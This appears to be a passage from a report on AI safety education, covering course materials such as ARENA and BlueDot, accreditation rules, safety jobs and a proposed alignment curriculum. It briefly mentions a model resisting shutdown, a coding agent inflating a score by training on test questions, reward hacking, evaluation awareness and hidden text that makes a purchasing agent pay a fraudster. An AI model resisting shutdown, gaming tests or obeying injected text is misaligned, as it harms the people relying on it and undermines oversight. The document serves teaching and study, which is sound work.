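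MAIA, the MIT student group, asks less of its participants, requiring no background in AI and only two hours a week. Its summer 2026 programme begins with a self-paced introduction to machine learning. Participants then discuss AI trends, outer alignment (problems such as reward hacking), inner alignment (problems such as goal misgeneralisation), threat models, oversight, interpretability and testing, governance, and careers.

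Students do the reading during the meeting. *AGISF adaptation for in-person groups*, an account of an earlier version at Harvard and MIT, reports that the organisers preferred this to take-home reading, although slow readers made it harder to run. A university seminar could easily copy the format.

### One ARENA exercise, step by step

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a five-week programme in London whose exercises anyone can download. Its founder, Callum McDougall, wrote a new chapter for 2026. *New ARENA material* describes each set of exercises, most of which take one or two days. Students work in notebooks that mix explanation with unfinished code, and automatic tests check each piece they write.

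One set covers the characters a language model can adopt. A chatbot normally answers as a helpful assistant, but it can drift into a stranger role, such as a mystic who speaks in riddles. Students begin by replicating research in which Anthropic found a direction in a model's internal activity that separates assistant-like characters from more fantastical ones. At any moment, that activity is a list of thousands of numbers, which researchers treat as the coordinates of a point. The point's position along the direction roughly measures how assistant-like the model is.

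Next, students test whether the direction affects behaviour by "steering" the model, which means shifting its activations along the direction while it writes. If steering away from the assistant end makes the model drift from the assistant character, the direction influences which character the model plays and is not just a by-product of it.

They then write a safeguard called activation capping. Let *h* be the model's activity and *v* the direction, scaled to length one and pointing towards the assistant. The model's position is *p* = *h* · *v*, and the student chooses a floor *f* below which it should not fall:

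- If *p* is at least *f*, leave *h* alone.
- If *p* is below *f*, replace *h* with *h* + (*f* − *p*)*v*.

For example, if the floor is 4 and the position is 1, the student adds three units of *v* to bring the position up to 4. This step does not change activity at right angles to *v*, which helps explain how capping can prevent drift without damaging the model's other abilities.

In the second half, students look for directions that correspond to particular traits, such as flattery. They write pairs of prompts, one that encourages the trait and one that discourages it. A second model scores the answers for the trait and for whether they make sense, and students discard the bad ones. The average difference in activity between the two groups of answers gives the trait's direction. If garbled answers get through, the direction may capture garbling as well as flattery.

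Other sets give more practice in research judgement. In one, students work out why a steering experiment failed. In another, they study a case where a model resisted being shut down, and change the environment to see whether the model is misaligned or misunderstood the task. This is good training for the problem Großmann raised, that a bad outcome alone does not prove misalignment.

These materials are not for beginners. McDougall recommends that students first build a transformer from scratch, and ARENA says the London programme is not entry-level. McDougall used to advise working without a coding assistant, but now leans towards using language models to move faster and completing by hand only the exercises that seem worth it.

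### What a university still has to add

| Material | Who can start | Mainly trains | Exercises | Version | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks | Students and practitioners | Vocabulary, argument | Projects in the online course | 2024 | Copy unchanged, non-commercially |
| *AI Safety Atlas* | Policymakers, engineers and others | Vocabulary, argument | Interactive exercises, discussion guides | 2024, updated in parts | Open source |
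| Ji and colleagues | Readers who know machine learning | Vocabulary | Tutorials on the website | February 2024 | Free to read |
| BlueDot's technical course | People who know how training works | Argument | Exercises, sample answers | 2026 | Adapt with credit |
| MAIA | Anyone | Vocabulary, argument | Discussion | Summer 2026 | Public reading lists |
| ARENA | Python programmers | Programming, research judgement | Notebooks with tests and solutions | 2026 | Public on GitHub |

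The biggest gap in these courses is assessment. BlueDot gives a certificate to people who complete the course. The Atlas certificates typically require students to attend 80 per cent of sessions, do the reading and submit a project. That is reasonable for students who take a course voluntarily, but a university has to show how well each student understood the subject.

ARENA's exercises come with tests, which could make grading easier, but Classmethod's *I tried out "ARENA," a free curriculum for learning AI safety* (2026) notes that the solutions are also public. A finished notebook is therefore little proof that a student understands the material. This report suggests grading a variation on an exercise instead. For example, students could raise the floor in the capping exercise, predict what will happen to the model's answers, run the experiment and explain any surprising results to an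 examiner.

Some of the discussion courses contain good exam questions. In Ngo's *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, a set of readings and exercises from 2022, students explain why certain badly behaved agents are not examples of goal misgeneralisation (they were pursuing exactly what their flawed scores rewarded), then design a small experiment that would show a real case. In MAIA's *Week 6*, students give the strongest case for and against relying on interpretability to detect deceptive AI, which would work unchanged as an essay title.

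Course credit depends partly on hours of work. One European credit represents 25 to 30 hours, so BlueDot's technical course would earn about one credit, and a six-credit course would need five or six times as much work. Projects can fill some of that time. In the Center for AI Safety's online course based on Hendrycks's book, participants spend the last four weeks on a project. The center's *Featured Projects* includes a method for detecting when an attacker has taken over the flow of work between several agents.

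### How quickly the materials date

BlueDot Impact's older pages are still online, so readers can follow one topic through several versions. In 2023, its *Unit 6* had two hours of reading on interpretability, much of it about the small parts of a network. Students learned how researchers find circuits, groups of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job. They also read about superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, and about probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity. A probe might show that the glove agent's internal activity represents an expiry date the agent never mentions.

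BlueDot Impact's current course gives less time to circuits. *Unit 4* starts with 35 minutes of introductory material, including an article that calls the search for mechanistic explanations misguided. The second half has an hour of reading on more practical methods, such as monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers and studying "model organisms", which are models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw. All five core readings from 2023 are gone, even from the optional lists. The unit still covers probes, but with a different introduction.

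The shift had begun by 2024, when BlueDot Impact kept only one of those five as a core reading and added a debate about whether interpretability helps safety at all. BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* (2025) then announced a complete redesign. Staff had decided their courses weren't comprehensive enough after OpenAI's o3 model did much better on coding and mathematics tests than even experts had expected.

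In spring 2026, the week on interpretability and testing in MAIA's programme included alignment audits and tests of what models can do and tend to do. By summer, the programme outline also included evaluation awareness, meaning a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it, and a new technique for putting a model's internal activity into words.

Other topics change more slowly. MAIA's *Week 2* still assigns a 2020 article on specification gaming, in which systems exploit loopholes in their instructions. The same article was a core reading in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application* (2021), from which both MAIA's and BlueDot's courses developed. A lecturer could therefore reuse a lecture on specification gaming for several years but should expect to revise one on interpretability before every term.

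The Atlas team estimated that updating one section properly takes at least 20 hours. Each chapter has three to five sections, so updating all nine chapters would take at least 540 to 900 hours. The team said it could no longer keep up with new research without AI tools. The best argument for borrowing materials is that few lecturers have the time to keep their own current, while BlueDot has raised $71 million and employs staff to maintain its courses.

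### Where the materials come from

Many of these materials are based, closely or loosely, on an online course designed by Richard Ngo. In 2021, EA Cambridge, an effective altruism group, was running the course, with about 150 participants in the latest round. BlueDot grew out of that group, as Reynolds recounts in *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*. Students at Harvard and MIT adapted Ngo's curriculum for their own meetings. The Atlas developed from a seminar in France, and an earlier appeal on Manifund describes that seminar's original syllabus as "loosely inspired" by Ngo's course. TAISI (2025), a student group in Toronto, described its curriculum as almost a copy of BlueDot's.

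Ji and colleagues, many of them at Peking University, are further removed from Ngo's course, but they also cite Ngo for their four-step argument that misaligned AI could cause a catastrophe. Hendrycks's book does not obviously derive from the course, but his centre published the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

When courses share an origin, assumptions can pass more easily from one to the next without anyone defending them. In 2021, a former participant wrote that every required reading in the week on goals essentially took for granted that a very capable AI would have large-scale goals. The participant had assumed this too, until an essay by Ngo, assigned in an earlier round, showed that it wasn't logically necessary. Ngo agreed that students should consider the question and changed a reading. The new reading gave reasons why goal-directed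 AI seems likely, so students got an argument for the assumption but not the case against it.

The courses also aim to recruit AI safety researchers, which most university courses don't. BlueDot calls itself a talent pipeline, and the last unit of its technical course is about finding a way to contribute. ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to work on AI safety and advertises mainly where such people will see it. When BlueDot redesigned its courses, it interviewed more than 50 experts from "across the AI safety community". These methods are sensible for recruitment, but some students in a degree course will doubt that advanced AI is the most urgent problem, and they need to be able to get full marks.

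The organisers can reply that they assign critics' work. Besides the article against mechanistic explanations, BlueDot Impact's current unit recommends several sceptical pieces on interpretability. The outline of BlueDot's *AGI Strategy* includes a session called "Examining the objections". Even in 2022, Ngo's discussion questions covered how the prediction of transformative general AI might prove false.

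The sceptical readings give students more than one opinion, but they only partly answer the complaint that students hear from a single community. One of the sceptical pieces BlueDot recommends is by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a co-author of the Atlas. For criticism of relying on interpretability, MAIA mainly uses Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and has endorsed BlueDot's course. Both disagree with colleagues about which safety methods will work, but someone who thinks the whole field worries about the wrong risks would raise different objections.

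BlueDot's terms allow a lecturer to adapt the course to include those objections. A good way to do this would be to replace the unit on careers with readings by researchers who study the harm AI already does, and by others who doubt that general AI is close. Students could then write the best case they can for the view they find least convincing, and the lecturer could mark them on accuracy and reasoning, whichever side they take.

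## How much AI safety do ordinary computing and AI degrees require?

Nearly all the courses described so far are optional, so a computing student who doesn't go looking for AI safety will encounter it only if the degree requires it. Degree requirements depend partly on professional societies' curriculum guidelines, which universities are free to ignore, and on accreditors' criteria, which a degree must meet to be accredited.

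### The curriculum guidelines

About once a decade, two professional societies, ACM and the IEEE Computer Society, publish guidelines for computer science degrees. AAAI, a society for AI researchers, joined them for the latest edition, *Computer Science Curricula 2023* (2024), known as CS2023. It sets out 270 classroom hours of core material for every computer science student, including 12 on AI. Machine learning takes four of those 12 hours, applications and societal impact take three, and the other five go to general issues, search, and ways of representing knowledge.

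*Artificial Intelligence in the CS2023 Undergraduate Computer Science Curriculum*, by Eaton and Epstein, two members of the committee behind the AI chapter, gives a total of 16 hours because it includes four that AI shares with algorithms and mathematics. Even without those four, the total is an increase over the 2013 edition, which had no AI among the topics it expected every student to cover.

In the three hours on applications and societal impact, students should work through at least one use of AI, for example in medicine, and look for bias in the data, the algorithm and the evaluation. They should also get an overview of image generators and language models, and of six social issues: ethics, fairness, trust and explainability, privacy, human oversight and regulation, and sustainability. If a lecturer spends one of the three hours on the social issues, each gets ten minutes. A separate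 part of the guidelines gives 18 core hours to society, ethics and the profession, but those hours cover all of computing.

The AI chapter doesn't list alignment, reward hacking or RLHF at any level, even among its optional topics. Some of the topics it does list come close, and a lecturer could connect them to the glove-buying agents:

| Topic in the AI chapter | Who should study it | Connection to the glove agents |
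|---|---|---|
| Underspecified problems | Everyone | "Low price per glove" leaves out size and expiry date |
| Unintended consequences of machine learning | Everyone | The hospital fills its store with gloves that don't fit |
| Human autonomy and oversight | Everyone | A manager approves large orders |
| Two-player adversarial games | Students who specialise in AI | Weak, because both hospitals want low prices |
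| Inverse reinforcement learning | Optional | Working out a buyer's aim from past orders |
| Game theory, auctions, multi-agent learning | Optional | Two faithful agents both order 200 boxes |

Cooperation between AI systems gets less coverage than alignment here. Every student should learn to ask whether a problem involves one agent or several. Specialists go on to study games such as Connect Four, in which one player wins only if the other loses. Mixed-motive settings, where agents' interests partly overlap and partly conflict, would come up only in the optional material.

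The drafting history helps explain what the guidelines mean by ethics. According to ACM's *AI Gamma Revision Report* (2023), a reviewer complained that none of the 16 learning outcomes for machine learning mentioned ethics, and the committee agreed and added one. The published version of this seventeenth outcome is that students can describe ethical issues in the choice of data, its preparation, the algorithm and the presentation of results. The glove agent's programmers could have handled all four well, because their mistake was in the goal, which the outcome doesn't cover.

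It is hard to tell how closely universities follow the guidelines. Eaton and Epstein say the guidelines heavily influence degrees worldwide, but *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S.* (Muzny, Ithier and colleagues, 2026) found no documentation of any university applying them to its whole curriculum. Both may be right, since a department can borrow a list of topics without adopting the guidelines in full.

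### Accreditation and the new rules for AI degrees

ABET, an American accreditor, has more direct power over the degrees that seek its approval. Its *Criteria for Accrediting Computing Programs* (2025) require graduates of every accredited computing degree to be able to make informed judgements "based on legal and ethical principles". The curriculum must also cover security, privacy, and the effects of computing on individuals, organisations and society.

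An accredited computer science degree must also include at least 40 credit hours of computer science. (A credit hour is roughly one hour of class a week for a semester, and an American bachelor's degree usually takes 120.) The required topics include algorithms, operating systems and networking, but not AI. A university could therefore offer an accredited computer science degree in which students never study AI or AI safety.

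ABET has been writing separate criteria for degrees with "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or similar terms in their titles. In October 2024, it put CSAB, the member society that leads on its computing criteria, in charge of this work. ABET published a draft for comment in October 2025, and its computing commission approved a revised text in July 2026. According to CSAB (2026), the final vote was due on 6 November 2026, and the criteria would take effect in autumn 2027 if approved.

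CSAB's *Approved and Proposed Computing Criteria Changes* (2026) gives the wording that went forward to that vote. It differs from the draft in several ways:

| | Draft, October 2025 | Revised text, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum coursework | 42 credit hours of AI | 42 credit hours of AI and computing |
| What graduates can do | Design and implement AI-based solutions | Design, implement and evaluate them |
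| Ethics and security topic | "Ethics and responsible AI" | "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" |
| Mathematics and statistics | 9 credit hours, including data visualisation | 9 credit hours, without data visualisation |
| Major project | Listed | Not listed, but the general criteria already ask for a project or similar experience |

The change to the 42 hours is probably a clarification, because the draft already counted programming, data structures and algorithms as AI topics. Adding "secure" is an improvement because it gives departments a reason to teach students about attacks, such as the hidden text that makes a purchasing agent pay a fraudster. Neither version mentions safety or alignment.

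Adding "evaluate" may matter more than adding "secure", because evaluating AI systems would now be part of an outcome, while "secure" is part of a topic. ABET only requires a degree to cover a topic. "Secure, ethical, and responsible AI" is one of seven fundamental topics, and the criteria set no minimum time for any of them, so a few lectures might be enough. For an outcome, the department must regularly assess how far students achieve it and use the results to improve the degree. But a department could still teach evaluation as measuring average performance, and the glove agent would do very well on a test of average price.

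ABET requires cybersecurity degrees to teach much more about protection. Their graduates must be able to keep operations going "in the presence of risks and threats", and the curriculum must cover eight areas of security, from data to society as a whole. A similar requirement for AI degrees might be that graduates can identify ways an AI system could cause harm and reduce them. Cybersecurity is an older subject with more agreement about its content, which may be why its criteria are so detailed.

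The new criteria will also reach few students at first. Muzny and colleagues cite a Stanford report that found only 104 AI bachelor's graduates, from 19 American universities, in 2023. That number will rise as universities open new programmes, but rules for all computing degrees currently affect far more students.

ABET is considering a change to those rules too. The proposal would add "including the responsible use of artificial intelligence" to the required topic on tools necessary for computing practice. CSAB expects a year of public comment before final action in autumn 2027. The wording is about using AI, so a course could satisfy it by teaching students to check a coding assistant's work and disclose that they used it. Students would not have to consider how to choose a goal for an AI system of their own.

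A less prominent ABET proposal may do more for safety. Graduates must already be able to recognise their professional responsibilities, and the proposal would define these as obligations to individuals, organisations, society and the environment. Lecturers would then have a good reason to ask about people who are affected by a transaction but not part of it, such as the patients of the small clinic that gets no gloves.

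### What AI majors and minors require

Muzny and colleagues studied what American universities require, using information from 569 institutions that together produced 86 per cent of the country's computer science graduates in 2023. Search tools and a language model found the relevant web pages. People corrected the links, about a third of which were wrong, and checked the type of every programme.

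By April 2026, 249 of the institutions (44 per cent) had at least one AI programme. The researchers found 73 AI majors, up from 62 at the end of January, and 89 minors. They could analyse the requirements of 66 majors and 87 minors:

| Required course | AI majors | AI minors |
|---|---|---|
| General AI | 92% | 78.2% |
| AI ethics or responsible AI | 37.9% | 24.1% |

An ethics course is compulsory in 25 of the 66 majors and 21 of the 87 minors. About as many majors require deep learning or language processing, each of which is compulsory in slightly more than a third. Beyond general AI and machine learning, which 77 per cent of majors require, universities agree on very little about what should be compulsory. Required AI courses add up to 3 credits in one major and 42 in another.

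Minors have less room, averaging 19 credits in total. Of the 87 minors, 59 have only one specific course that every student must take. In those minors, requiring an ethics course could mean that students no longer have to take general AI.

The survey may undercount ethics teaching because it counts whole courses. ACM, IEEE-CS and AAAI recommend teaching ethics alongside the technical methods instead of in separate sessions. Eaton and Epstein explain that the same method can raise different issues in different uses. In their example, a language model that writes dialogue for a video game needs less scrutiny than one that summarises legal texts for a criminal defence. A department that follows the recommendation may have no ethics course for the survey to count. But students can easily miss a topic scattered across several courses, especially if nobody examines them on it.

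The survey also doesn't cover the requirements of ordinary computer science degrees, or of the 118 AI concentrations it found within other degrees. Concentrations are the most common kind of AI programme, probably because a department can set one up without the one to two years of approvals that a new degree needs.

Some new programmes make the subject compulsory. Berkeley plans to launch a one-year master's degree in AI and machine learning in autumn 2027. Its six required courses cover statistics, deep learning and responsible AI, among other subjects, according to the University of California Academic Senate (2026).

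### What an ethics requirement leaves out

A "responsible AI" course could include a good deal of alignment, and Muzny and colleagues did not examine what the ethics courses teach. But the official lists suggest that most of the time would go to other topics. CS2023 emphasises bias, fairness, privacy and explainability, and ABET's current criteria for data science degrees name "legitimate use and algorithmic fairness" as parts of data ethics.

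These topics suit a system that screens job applicants. Students would check whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men, whether the applicants agreed to this use of their data, and whether the employer can explain a rejection. These checks help prevent harm, so they count as AI safety in the broad sense.

The same checks would not catch the glove agent's mistake. The agent uses no patient data and applies the same rule to every supplier. The hospital can also explain each order truthfully, because the agent always bought the cheapest gloves. To find the fault, a student has to look for cases where the agent scores well without doing what the hospital wanted. Goal misgeneralisation would be harder to find, because explanations of past orders might not reveal it until conditions changed.

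Ethics requirements also tend to concern one system and the people it affects. The two hospitals' agents could each pass an ethics review and still increase the bill by hoarding.

### Should alignment be compulsory?

The strongest practical argument against a new requirement is that degrees are already full. AI majors take up 55 per cent of a student's credits on average, and one takes up 89 per cent. The CS2023 task force shrank the common core to leave room for specialisation. Eaton and Epstein report that industry and large departments press for more core material while small departments press for less, and they call the resulting AI curriculum "one-size-fits-none".

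More requirements can also cost students money. Blake (2026), in *How Will Trump's New Rule Change Programmatic Accreditation?*, reports broad agreement among policy experts that trade groups have too much influence over certain accreditors, and that this influence makes degrees longer and more expensive. That is a reason to be suspicious when members of any profession, including AI safety researchers, ask for their subject to become compulsory.

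What to teach is also unsettled. Committee members disagreed about what belonged in the AI core, and outsiders disagreed more. When the committee asked AAAI's members about a nearly final draft, some thought it neglected classical AI, while others thought it looked archaic. Agreeing on alignment content would be harder still, because researchers do not share a definition of alignment. The guidelines also have to last about ten years, but BlueDot replaced all its core readings on interpretability in less than three.

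But the committee has already put a fast-moving subject in the core. Large language models came into wide use during the 18 months between the first draft and the final version. The committee asked only for a high-level overview of their uses and shortcomings, and left the choice of examples to lecturers. It could treat alignment the same way, starting with specification gaming, which goes out of date more slowly than interpretability.

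An elective also can't replace a requirement, because it mostly attracts students who already care about AI safety. A programmer who connects an AI purchasing agent to a hospital's bank account may never have thought about the subject. A few compulsory hours would at least teach that programmer to test more than whether the agent finds a low price.

The objections are therefore good reasons not to require a full course on alignment, but they are much weaker against requiring a few hours. This report proposes starting with the time that CS2023 already sets aside for every student to study one application of AI, including how to handle an underspecified problem. That application could be an agent with a badly chosen goal. Instructors could give students the agent's excellent scores and ask them to write a test that it would fail. In an AI degree under ABET's new criteria, the department could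 also use this exercise to help assess whether students can evaluate AI systems.

Lecturers can do all of this under the current rules, but only if they think of it. ABET could prompt them by changing its proposed wording for all computing degrees from "responsible use" of AI to "responsible design and use". The year of public comment would be a good time to suggest this change.

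## What work must graduates be able to do?

A few compulsory hours would introduce every computing student to AI safety, but people who work in the field need much more training. The training they need depends on the job, and the jobs are changing quickly because AI now does part of the work.

### Six kinds of work

Alignment and interpretability researchers run experiments. A researcher might retrain the glove agent to account for sizes, then examine the model's internals to find out why it still favours the first supplier on its list. Most of the technical courses described above prepare students mainly for this work.

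Evaluators judge what a model can do and how dangerous it might be, which can be hard. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the non-profit METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR used interviews and about 11 weeks of company data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. An evaluator still has to reach a conclusion and tell readers which parts of it they can't check.

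Security staff protect systems from outside attackers and, increasingly, from their employer's own AI agents. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters story published by KSL. Anthropic screens every action before an agent carries it out. That month it blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. Someone has to decide what the filter should catch and find out whether a blocked action was an attack, a mistake or a false alarm.

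Safety engineers at companies turn research into products. For example, they might have to reduce harmful answers without making a model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS, which runs research fellowships in AI safety, reports that the leading labs fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, and that nobody can study this work outside those labs. A university can still teach part of it, such as how to navigate a large codebase that other people wrote.

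Governments need people to test models and to write and apply rules. In interviews with MATS, employers complained that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how policy gets made. Much of this is hard to learn from reading, so a placement in a government office may teach more than another policy essay.

Conceptual and theoretical researchers study systems that nobody has built yet. The off-switch argument and the table of two hospitals ordering gloves are small examples of this work. CoRe Safe AI, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon, welcomes the growth of experiments but warns that studying only today's systems could distract researchers from later problems.

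### How many jobs there are

Few people work on AI safety full-time. Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) estimated that roughly 373 of more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, work on safety, according to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*. The estimate is rough because it lacks a clear definition of safety work. With non-profits, universities and government institutes included, the field probably has more than a thousand people.

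By comparison, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimates that 519,000 people in the United States were developing AI systems in March 2026. It counted 331,445 advertisements for such jobs in 2025. Most graduates who build AI will therefore work outside a safety team.

Job advertisements at the leading labs also suggest growing demand for people who can help clients deploy AI. Epoch AI found that sales and related work grew from 17 to 31 per cent of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18 to 28 per cent of OpenAI's. Much of the growth was in technical jobs of this kind. Someone in one of these jobs might set up a hospital's purchasing agent, and would have a better chance of preventing the glove mistake than most alignment researchers.

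### What employers lack

In 2024, MATS described three types of researcher. Connectors create new research agendas, iterators run experiments within existing ones, and amplifiers manage projects and help others work. Safety teams at the largest labs most wanted iterators, while growing organisations of 10 to 30 people most wanted amplifiers.

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees still wanted iterators, but most of the technical organisations expected connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over routine experiments. Within two to five years, organisations expected to need fewer junior people to carry out technical work.

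Senior people who can supervise others were in shortest supply. Without them, employers look for recruits who need little supervision, and they give more weight to a recommendation from a researcher they know than to credentials or publications. General academic references don't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant". Employers found research taste the most essential skill and the hardest to develop. It is the ability to choose a promising question, keep the project to a sensible size and decide what to do next without constant guidance.

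MATS calls its report a synthesis of impressions, and MATS runs the kind of fellowship that, according to the report, plays a crucial role in hiring. The interviewer also acknowledged that nobody had formally checked how well the 2024 findings held up. The interviews are reasonable evidence about which skills are scarce, but a university shouldn't use them to predict how many graduates will find work.

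### How much of the work AI already does

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. If people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, review will become the bottleneck.

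AI is also changing research. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular figures on how much of this work AI does. Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from about 1 per cent early in the year. It collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work, but KSL reports that it did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind the 26 per cent, so that figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

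CORE-Bench tests whether AI can reproduce a paper's results when given its code and data. The success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024. Fifteen months later, Anthropic says, models had practically solved it. Rerunning a paper's code is therefore no longer much evidence of a student's skill. The valuable part of a replication assignment is now choosing which condition to vary and explaining what happens.

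AI agents can also design experiments. Anthropic gave a group of them an open alignment problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weaker model's performance and the stronger model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

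### Testing research judgement

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tried to measure one part of research taste separately from programming. They created eight tasks, on topics such as choosing training data and making a model resist malicious prompts. In each attempt at a task, a model or a human expert described experiments in words, and an AI coder ran them and reported the results. The study tested 20 models and 24 experts, and the experts were not allowed to use AI to design or interpret experiments. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip, over at most five days.

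Jaffe and Sherburn then compared how much computing a model and the best expert needed to reach the same score. For example, if the expert took 40 hours and the model matched the expert's final score after 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged a multiplier of 2.3 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. The best models' multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores relative to the experts' doubled only about every 15 months, so the speed at which models reach a good answer is improving much faster than the quality of their best answers.

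The experts were still better at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. Students can practise measuring this variation with the glove agent. Suppose a change to its training raises its success rate in simulated shortages from 70 to 73 per cent. If repeated training of the old version gives anything from 67 to 74 per cent, the change may have had no effect.

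People may also be needed to decide what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. This evidence is weaker because the drop was not statistically significant and the experts in the comparison had known the scoring method.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no component that was new to the literature in any of the 540 model submissions they classified, or in any of the experts' submissions, so their study doesn't show that people are better than models at inventing things. They did not test the choice of problem.

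### Can people check work they could not have done?

Anthropic concludes that people's advantage, for now, is in choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends. If so, courses should spend less time on programming and more on framing questions and checking answers. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) offers some support. In about 400,000 coding sessions, people mostly decided what to do and Claude mostly decided how to do it. People in every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks, and Claude did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. Someone who knows the subject, such as a nurse working on a question about gloves, might therefore direct a coding agent better than a programmer who doesn't.

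The objection is that nobody can check work they could not have done themselves. Employers told MATS that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed and correct it, while junior engineers often accept it and build something that has to be rewritten. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and found both hope and concern about AI's effect on their work. One employee later described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I’ve been up to anymore". The coding study also counted people as successful whenever they achieved what they set out to do, so it would count the programmers who told the glove agent to find the lowest price as successful.

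Taken literally, the objection is too strong, because a ward manager who can't program can still open a box and see that the gloves don't fit. Judging the work is harder when there is no such easy check. For example, a coding agent might report an excellent test score because it trained the model on the test questions, and a student who has never set up an experiment may not think to look for this. A similar mistake, training on data reserved for checking progress, was the most common violation Jaffe and Sherburn found in the invalid submissions.

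It is less clear that students have to write everything by hand to develop this judgement. Senior engineers have written a lot of code, but they have also spent years watching systems fail. This report proposes that students build each core method once by hand on a small model, then direct an agent to build a larger version in which the lecturer has planted an error. For example, they might fit a reward to 50 human comparisons themselves before supervising an agent that uses 50,000. McDougall similarly advises ARENA students to do by hand only the exercises that seem worth it.

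### Are long degrees too slow?

Humans may soon lose their advantage in research judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful approach and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how the session ended, rated the best model's suggestion above the researcher's choice 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. This suggests that models are improving, but it doesn't show that they choose better than people in general, because the test included only moments when researchers had chosen badly.

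Jaffe and Sherburn also put their results into an existing forecasting model. Its median date for superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. A student who starts a four-year degree in autumn 2027 will graduate in 2031, and a doctorate would take several more years. If the forecast is right, that student will graduate too late to help with the most important work and would do better to take a short course now.

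One reply is that the forecast could easily be wrong. Jaffe and Sherburn call their calculation a naive extrapolation, and the tasks they used were small and could be scored quickly and clearly. Anthropic also accepts that progress could stall, though it thinks this is unlikely.

Short courses also may not produce the people employers need most. The field already has many promising beginners and too few people to supervise them. Some employers told MATS that even a three-month fellowship is often too short to show whether someone can work independently. University supervisors can observe a student for years and could then write the detailed evaluations that employers want.

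The choice between a master's degree and a doctorate depends heavily on when human research is expected to stop mattering. Suppose one student starts a one-year master's in autumn 2027 and another starts a five-year doctorate. If human research stops mattering in autumn 2030, the first has two useful years after graduating and the second has none. If it stops mattering in autumn 2040, they have 12 and eight. If both dates are equally likely, the averages are seven years and four, so the doctorate is the better choice only if it makes each year more than 1.75 times as valuable. Counting the research that doctoral students do during their training would favour the doctorate. The calculation also treats all years as equally important, while someone who expects superintelligence soon would give the next few much more weight.

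Universities can plan a degree without settling which forecast is right. They could teach alignment in the first year instead of the last and offer a recognised qualification after each year. Students who believe the short forecasts could then leave early with usable skills, and the others could stay.

### Skills to test

The table below is this report's own proposal for what graduates should be able to show an examiner, based on the work described above.

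| Job | Typical task | Skill to test |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment or interpretability researcher | Find out whether new training fixed the glove agent's goal | Choose the next experiment and decide whether a gain is larger than chance variation |
| Evaluator | Assess a company's model using partly confidential evidence | State a conclusion, how certain it is and what would change it |
| Security engineer | Stop an agent from obeying instructions hidden on a web page | Find an attack that the current filter misses, then block it without stopping ordinary orders |
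| Safety engineer in a company | Add a spending limit to a large existing system | Find a design fault in AI-written code and show that the repair makes nothing else worse |
| Government tester or regulator | Decide whether a safety case justifies using an agent in hospitals | Explain the weakest step to a non-expert and name the body with power to act |
| Conceptual or theoretical researcher | Predict how faithful agents will behave when supplies are short | Identify the assumption the argument depends on and show what happens without it |
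| Engineer who deploys AI for clients | Set up a purchasing agent | Turn a vague request into a goal, and write a test that a high-scoring but useless agent would fail |

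## What should a course on AI alignment cover?

The jobs in the table above all call for the habit of noticing when a system scores well without doing what people wanted, and working out why. This report proposes nine core topics to build this habit. The undergraduate version assumes some programming and basic probability. The graduate extensions assume roughly what Harvard (2025) asks of students in its safety course, including an undergraduate machine learning course and the ability to train a basic neural network.

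| Topic | Undergraduate core | Graduate extension | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| How models are trained | Follow a model from text predictor to assistant | Take a small model through every stage | Say which stage could have caused a fault |
| Learning from preferences | Fit rewards to people's comparisons by hand | Prove what the trained model will do | Predict the effect of a wrong reward |
| Flawed objectives | Find a useless answer that scores well | Work out when more training starts to do harm | Test a goal before using it |
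| Unexpected generalisation | Move the coin in a game like CoinRun | Replicate emergent misalignment with controls | Tell a wrong reward from a wrongly learned goal |
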